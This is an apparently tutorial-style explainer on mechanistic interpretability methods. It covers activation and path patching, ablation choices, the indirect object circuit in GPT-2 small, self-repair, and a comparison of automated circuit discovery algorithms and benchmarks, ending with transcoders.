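Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch. The effect is (2.5 + 1.0)/(4.0 + 1.0) = 0.7, so patching this one activation restores 70 per cent of the behaviour. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the behaviour fully.

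A small positive effect can be misleading. If a patch broke the model so that it gave both names the same logit, the difference would rise from −1.0 to 0 and the effect would be 0.2. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising), which tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results for the same head. Suppose that the head with the effect of 0.7 has a near-duplicate elsewhere in the model. When researchers corrupt the head in the clean run, the duplicate still performs the same function, and the logit difference might fall only from 4.0 to 3.5.

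Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two tiny circuits in which a component C reads from A and B. The table shows which components a researcher finds by patching one at a time.

| Circuit | Clean value patched in | Corrupted value patched in |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone also has no effect when either input is enough for C, since B is still clean. Real circuits contain both arrangements, so an interchange test patches a head in both directions.

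A clean activation also carries the results of earlier computation. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron detects the combination and predicts "Prize". Patching that neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run is enough to restore "Prize", but the neuron could not have produced that activation without the head.

### Patching single paths

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Suppose head A and a later head B both matter. A might act only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. Ordinary patching of A can give the same result in both cases.

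Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. In Wang and colleagues' version, the sender is a head and the receiver is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of later heads. They first run the model on both prompts and save the activations. Then they rerun the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, and record the receiver's resulting input. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, recompute everything after it, and measure the logit difference. Freezing the other heads prevents the change from reaching the receiver through a third head, but it can still pass through MLP layers, which they recompute and count as part of the direct path.

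*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the idea into a formal way of stating where in a model a behaviour is located. *The Same But Different* (2024) notes that path patching by itself only identifies the important heads. To learn what information those heads move, researchers have to examine attention patterns and weights and run experiments designed for each head.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

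Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the result depends on what researchers put in its place.

The simplest replacement is zero, but this also removes a head's average output, which later components may rely on as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during post-training, includes zero ablation for cases with no contrast pair, with a warning that it necessarily puts the model in an abnormal state.

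Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share, so a poor reference set can preserve the information that the researcher wants to remove. Every Mary and John prompt repeats a name, so an average over such prompts would preserve the fact that a name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, and did so within each template to keep the grammatical role of each position the same. Even with a good reference set, the average may not resemble any activation that the model produces.

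Resampled ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. The component really does produce this output, but it carries information from the other prompt, so a single replacement can push the answer in an arbitrary direction. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts. On average, the replacements brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero, but the results varied a lot between replacements. A resampled output can also form a combination with the rest of the residual stream that no real prompt would produce.

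### The indirect object circuit, traced back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At each step they used path patching to find the heads that fed into those they had already found, patching in activations from a prompt with three unrelated names. Then they examined what the new heads did. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

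**Name movers.** Wang and colleagues began with the heads that directly affect the logits from the last position, "to". Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To see what the heads copy, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. So these heads attend to a name and raise its logit. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend in the same way but lower the name's logit. The researchers speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

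**S-inhibition heads.** The S stands for the subject, John. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so something has to direct them to Mary. The researchers looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries (an example of Q-composition) and found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. From "to", these attend mainly to the second "John". Patching their effect on the queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

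The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the position where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers patched in outputs from prompts that changed one signal, the other, or both:

| Signal about the name | Logit difference, position signal intact | Logit difference, position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
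| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but position matters more. Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer John. The effects roughly add up. If an intact signal counts as 1, an inverted one as −1 and a name signal from unrelated names as 0, the logit difference is close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal.

**Duplicate token and induction heads.** The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so they must get that information from the second "John". The researchers traced their value inputs back to four heads active there. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it, "went", as induction heads do, and they also passed the standard induction test on repeated random tokens. In this circuit, their output points to the earlier "John" instead of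 predicting that "went" will come next. When the researchers changed the position signal in the output of all four heads, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

Tracing the keys of the S-inhibition heads turned up three more heads with similar but blurrier attention patterns: 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9.

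**Previous token heads.** Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" showed that these heads rely on two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

**Backup name movers.** Finally, the researchers removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over. Of the eight they selected, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two respond to one occurrence of "John".

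| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of the name |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid John and his first position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
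| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | a mark that "John" came just before |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | one or both names | mostly raises the logit of a name after the name movers are removed |

First, the previous token heads mark "went" as following "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads then find the earlier "John" and record its position. Next, the S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

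Parts of the account are still missing. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads write a position, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLP layers intact throughout. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first turned the average logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads pass information along and takes the work of the MLP layers for granted. (How well it reproduces the full model, and whether it holds on other prompts, is a matter for the tests in a later section.)

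Ordinary patching of one head at a time would have missed much of this. Zhang and Nanda tried it on the same task, corrupting the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary". Using the logit difference as their metric, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

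### Self-repair after ablation

The name movers had the largest positive direct effects on the answer, but removing all three barely changed it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes backup parts useful during training. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

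*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* ablated whole layers of a model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, it compared the layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with the total change in that logit after ablation. On most prompts and in most layers, the total change was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also disturbs everything that depends on it. In one example, when attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also compensated by lowering it less once the layer that had raised it was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

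A head can look unimportant when it is removed, even if no other component takes over its job. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a logit, which causes a later MLP layer to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

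Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which no one would call a backup. A head that supports the right answer usually writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then:

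change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, ablation completely removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in the divisor has offset more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication. Zero ablation can make the problem worse. For one head in a small model, the ratio was above 1 on every token examined after zero ablation, compared with about 91 per cent of tokens after resampling.

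Part of the evidence for backup heads, which looks like the model repairing itself, is therefore a side effect of the experiment. The backup name movers may not exist only as backups, since some of them move names on other kinds of text. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads might be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one to act signals to the others that it is done. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so the next head would do the job. They offer this as speculation, and note that previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way.

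Incomplete repair still lets circuit analysis find the most important heads, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and 30 per cent of a large effect is still visible. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline heads, and heads on narrow tasks where repair may be complete. A weak result from ablating one head is therefore poor evidence that the head plays no part in a behaviour, especially if direct logit attribution gives it a large share. Ablating suspected duplicates together is a better test.

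### Patching a direction instead of a whole component

A component's activation usually carries several features, so researchers may want to patch only one. To patch a prompt B from a prompt A along a direction *v* of length 1, they replace the part of B's activation that lies along *v* with A's:

patched activation = activation on B + (v · activation on A − v · activation on B) v

Distributed alignment search uses training to find the *v* whose patch best produces the desired change in output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work by switching on a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

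Their smallest example is a network that returns its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Normally, only the third unit contributes to the output. The first is disconnected from it, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit has not changed. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and transferred it to the dormant one.

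The MLP layers of a transformer leave plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the MLP layer that sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, to carry the position signal. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference, with 100 per cent meaning that it fell to zero:

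| Patch | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream after it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer, but replacing only one direction moved it almost halfway to the wrong one. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. In the residual stream, where the known circuit passes the position signal, replacing the whole activation had a strong effect, and the effect of replacing the learned direction remained after the same removal.

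Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include a disconnected part. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

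That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. The vector gives 5 again if it is scaled back to length 1, as the patching formula requires. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because this network has a single output and every direction that affects it leaves the same remainder. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the test does separate the MLP direction from the residual stream direction.

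Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, while their own studies often reach much higher rates, around 85 per cent in one. They see the low rate as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often share a signal, and three components that each shifted the logit difference by half would together change the answer.

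The underlying disagreement is about what counts as a discovery. Wu and colleagues consider a pathway that an intervention can activate to be a fact about the network and worth finding. But a circuit is supposed to explain what the model does on ordinary prompts, and the −8 per cent is strong evidence that the MLP direction does not explain this. The result could in principle also arise if the layer contained two position signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain signals that cancel in the same way.

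The obvious safeguard against a misleading direction is to patch the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) does this and finds that in the residual stream, too, the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. A larger effect is therefore not enough to show that a direction is misleading. Checking the size of the edit doesn't show this either, because a change along one direction is never larger than the full swap, even when it activates a dormant pathway.

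## Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit by using the results of each round of patching to plan the next. This is slow, so researchers have written algorithms to do the search. These algorithms treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the token input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the logits. Each node has an edge to every later node, because its output stays in the residual stream. The algorithms look for a small set of edges that still produces the behaviour when all other edges carry their values from the corrupted prompt.

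The graph for GPT-2 small has 158 nodes. Each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value. A head in the second layer reads from 14 earlier nodes through each input, so it has 42 incoming edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the total for the whole graph as 32,491 edges. Counted the same way, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.6 million edges.

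The direct approach is to patch each edge in turn, which takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per edge. Larger models have more edges, and each pass takes more computation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this took too much computation even on GPT-2 small and tried it only on a smaller model. Even with more computing power, this approach would still miss edges that can substitute for each other.

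### Pruning one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the repeated patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). People still have to set up the task, decide how finely to divide the model into nodes, and work out the function of each part that ACDC keeps.

ACDC takes the graph, a set of contrast pairs and a threshold τ. It usually measures the output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The search runs as follows:

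1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Start with all edges in the circuit, and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, replace one incoming edge's activation with its corrupted value and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. If the divergence from the full model rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
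5. Repeat for the remaining incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

Suppose that τ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.030. Removing edge A would raise it to 0.034, so ACDC removes A. Removing edge B would then raise it to 0.060, so ACDC keeps B. Because A is already gone when ACDC tests B, the search can handle two edges that act as backups for each other, removing the first and keeping the second. But which edge it keeps depends on the order of testing. The threshold also limits only the increase in divergence from each removal, so thousands of small increases can add up.

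ACDC needs no backward passes (the runs that compute gradients), but it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. It can skip testing the edges into any node whose outgoing edges have all been removed. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports between about 3,400 and 20,000 forward passes per behaviour for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small.

ACDC's best-known success is on the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. It kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Its results on other tasks are less reliable. On the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but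 did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted activations. Researchers studying a new behaviour can't easily tell which setting to trust, because they have no known circuit to check the results against.

### Estimating every edge from one gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces thousands of patching experiments with an estimate. Take an edge from node *u* to node *v*. The input to *v* is a sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge changes that input by exactly the difference between *u*'s corrupted and clean outputs. The gradient at *v*'s input gives the effect of a small change there on the logit difference. Multiplying the two gives a first-order estimate:

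estimated effect of u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · gᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are *u*'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and gᵥ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to *v*'s input on the clean prompt.

In a made-up example, zᵤ is (2, 1), z′ᵤ is (0, 1.5) and gᵥ is (0.5, −0.4). The output changes by (−2, 0.5), so corrupting this edge should change the logit difference by an estimated −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2. If another node's output changes by (0, 0.5), its edge to *v* has an estimated effect of −0.2, using the same gradient. One backward pass gives the gradient at every input in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges. Researchers average the scores over many contrast pairs, rank the edges by absolute size and keep the top *k*.

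Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which people had already found circuits. On average, EAP was better at distinguishing the edges in those circuits from other edges. In the indirect object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores with an absolute value above 0.25.

This is odd, because EAP only approximates what ACDC measures, and the approximation is poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained 27 per cent of the variance in the real patching effects, and the largest estimates were too high. The known circuits are also an imperfect standard, since the people who found them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept than by using EAP alone. They recommend this combination, in which the faster EAP narrows the search before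 the slower ACDC runs.

### Repairing the flat gradient

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but patching often makes a large one. Suppose the logit difference equals an edge's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The clean activation is 3 and the corrupted activation is 0. Corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token can cause the same error.

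EAP fails when the metric is KL divergence. It takes gradients at the unpatched model, whose divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value. Every gradient is therefore zero, and so is every score.

Hanna and colleagues repair this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring which input tokens matter. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over *m* points between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

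estimated effect of u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵥ(k)

To get gᵥ(k), Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, *k*/*m* of the way from corrupted to clean, and run the model on the blend. In the example above, five points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 have slopes of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.2, so the estimated effect is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, and more points would bring the estimate closer. They found that five points were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP.

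They tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small by corrupting all edges outside each circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted prompt. On the task of choosing a verb to agree with "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP picked had no incoming edges, so they received only corrupted input, and removing them left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP also missed the essential edge from the token input to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG avoided this failure.

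EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks, but it didn't always match real patching. On the indirect object task, measured by the logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's errors aren't consistently smaller than EAP's. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges correctly.

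### Learning a mask

Attribution scores each edge on its own. A learned mask lets the search adjust all edges together. Each edge gets a number *i* between 0 and 1 and carries a mixture of its two values:

value on the edge = i × clean value + (1 − i) × corrupted value

Training changes the mask values and leaves the model's weights alone. It minimises the divergence from the full model plus a penalty on the total of the mask values, which pushes the values for unneeded edges towards 0. After training, researchers round each value to 0 or 1. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, masks edges this way. Subnetwork probing, an earlier method that Conmy and colleagues adapted, masks whole components. Other researchers have trained masks to look for neurons behind refusal.

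Every training step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the user has to choose how heavily to penalise circuit size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested one mask method, uniform gradient sampling, in *MIB* (2025), but had enough memory to run it on only their two smallest models. A flexible search can also find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues ran subnetwork probing on control networks that lacked the trained model's ability at induction. It still made some progress at matching their outputs, and made more when it replaced activations with zeros. This suggests that the method is somewhat prone to this error.

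In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues (2025) put a trainable gate on each attention head and train the gates on ordinary next-token prediction, without contrast pairs. They train the gates twice, once with a push towards open gates and once with a push towards closed ones. A head whose gate stays open both times helps with the task, and one whose gate closes both times interferes with it. If the gate follows the push each time, the head is irrelevant to the task. The method sorts heads by their effect but doesn't show how they connect.

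### Following the largest contributions

Information flow routes, a method from Ferrando and Voita (2024), also works without contrast pairs. It runs the model on an ordinary prompt and compares each node's output with the input of the later node that receives it. If the two vectors are very similar, it keeps the edge, on the assumption that the earlier node supplied much of the later node's input. This takes one forward pass and no backward passes.

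However, a large contribution may be unrelated to the behaviour under study. Suppose one head writes (3, 0) on every prompt, and another writes (0.2, 0.5) when the answer is "Mary" and (0.2, −0.5) when it is "John". The first head contributes most to the sum, so the method scores it higher, although only the second head's output depends on the answer. The method does not test what happens when an edge is removed.

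| Method | Input | Output | Passes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | contrast pairs, threshold | a set of edges | one forward per edge tested | sensitive to the measure, threshold and order; misses negative heads |
| EAP | contrast pairs | a score for each edge | 2 forward, 1 backward | scores of zero where the gradient is flat |
| EAP-IG | contrast pairs, number of blends | a score for each edge | about one forward and one backward per blend, usually 5 | needs very large circuits for some behaviours |
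| Learned masks | prompts, usually in contrast pairs, and a size penalty | a mask value for each edge or component | one forward and one backward per training step | high memory use; can fit a network that lacks the behaviour |
| Information flow routes | ordinary prompts | a similarity for each edge | 1 forward | keeps large contributions that don't affect the behaviour |

### Ranking on a common benchmark

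In most papers until 2025, researchers tested their method on tasks and measures they had chosen themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues compares methods on four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each method must produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges upwards, so that the result doesn't depend on a single threshold. The benchmark computes the faithfulness *f* of each circuit from its logit difference, on the scale Hanna and colleagues used, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

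Two scores summarise the curve of *f* against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits had an *f* of 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be 1.5, which is excellent, but its CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. Such circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out components that work against it. CMD penalises this difference, so it suits a researcher who wants to explain what the model does.

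The table gives CMD for some of the combinations. The last column shows how often each method ranks a true edge above a false one in a model trained to contain a known circuit.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
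| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution of whole nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
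| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average on both scores. The version that blends activations inside the model came close, but the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. Plain EAP did better than both versions on the hard science questions. Choosing whole nodes usually did worse than choosing edges, because including a node adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit.

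Patching every edge did badly on Qwen, even though it measures the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of corrupting each edge alone may not predict the effect of corrupting many together. Information flow routes usually beat random edges but did worse than them in three of eleven combinations. The benchmark tests circuits with corrupted activations, which favours methods that also use them to search. Its ranking does not include ACDC.

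Later in 2025, three teams entered eight new methods in a competition built on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a combination of existing methods got the highest CPR. It averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it scored 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Its team entered it for only three combinations of model and task, all with models of at most half a billion parameters, so it may not do as well on larger models.

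Another team used the EAP-IG scores but chose edges differently. An edge's score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, so they removed edges whose sign was unstable. Then they reserved a share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and chose the set of edges by integer programming, which optimises the whole selection at once. This gave very low CMD on most combinations, including 0.01 on indirect objects in Llama. But on multiple-choice questions in the same model it scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

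### A reusable search policy and a common toolkit

All these methods start over for each new behaviour. Khadka's MechRL instead trains one policy to prune circuits for many behaviours. EAP-IG first narrows GPT-2 small's graph to 3,000 edges. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all remaining edges out of one node, or stop. One forward pass then measures the faithfulness of the remaining circuit. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four variants each of the indirect-object, later-year and Python-documentation tasks) and tested it on seven others.

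Without further training, the policy found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges for the new behaviours, and these included most of the components that earlier researchers had named. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the edges it kept would not have been in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

The policy is still not the best choice for a single behaviour. The table compares circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.9:

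| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: passes | EAP-IG: edges | Policy: edges | Policy: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Later years | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Verb agreement (new) | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 | 2,539 |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 | 7,682 | none within 3,000 | 290 | 2,446 |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of the ten behaviours, and EAP-IG used much less computation. The table's pass counts for the policy omit about 600,000 passes for its original training. For the new behaviours, they also omit about 40,000 passes for a short round of extra training, which is more than running ACDC takes. Khadka claims only that a model can learn a pruning procedure that carries over to new behaviours, not that this saves computation. The policy's dependence on EAP-IG also limits the circuits it can find. Khadka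 had to exclude induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges.

A more practical obstacle is that each method usually comes with its own code and file format, and somebody has to write the contrast pairs. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library that runs thirteen search algorithms and stores their results in one format. They have tested six of the thirteen across several model families. To make the pairs, a user can supply a spreadsheet and templates for the clean and corrupted prompts. By default, the library drops pairs whose prompts have different numbers of tokens, because EAP subtracts activations position by position. This matters for refusal because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart can easily differ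 in length. Two of the tested algorithms need only clean prompts.

Seth and colleagues tested the six methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and compared the 15 highest-scoring nodes from each with 15 heads from the circuit of Wang and colleagues. EAP and its two tested variants each recovered 9 or 10 of the heads in 1 to 2.5 minutes. ACDC took 55 minutes and recovered two, but the library had forced its set of edges into a fixed number of nodes, so this result is weak evidence of how well ACDC searches for circuits. Seth and colleagues don't present the comparison as a general ranking.

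Contextual decomposition, one of the two algorithms that need only clean prompts, splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. It recovered none of the 15 heads, although its full circuit was highly faithful. Twelve of its 15 nodes were MLP layers, which the reference circuit omits because Wang and colleagues left them intact throughout. This explains part of the mismatch, but the other three nodes were attention heads, and none of them matched either.

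## Tracing paths between learned features

Finding that MLP layer 7 is part of a mechanism does not explain the mechanism, because the layer's neurons also work on many unrelated tasks. Attention heads have the same problem. An edge between two such components shows that information passes between them, but not what the information is. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds circuits out of learned features. The result is an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its main nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its edges are the estimated effects of those features on one another and on the next token.

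### From autoencoders to transcoders

The sparse autoencoders of 2023 identify features but don't show simple connections between them. Suppose a neuron in the next MLP layer outputs ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of two features. Raising f₁ from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 if f₂ is 1, but has no effect if f₂ is 0. The effect of one feature therefore depends on which others are active, and thousands of such neurons lie between one layer's features and the next layer's.

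A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer. Like an autoencoder, it uses sparse features, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The direct connection between two features is then a fixed number, the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second feature's encoder vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reports that transcoders trained on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters were at least on par with autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

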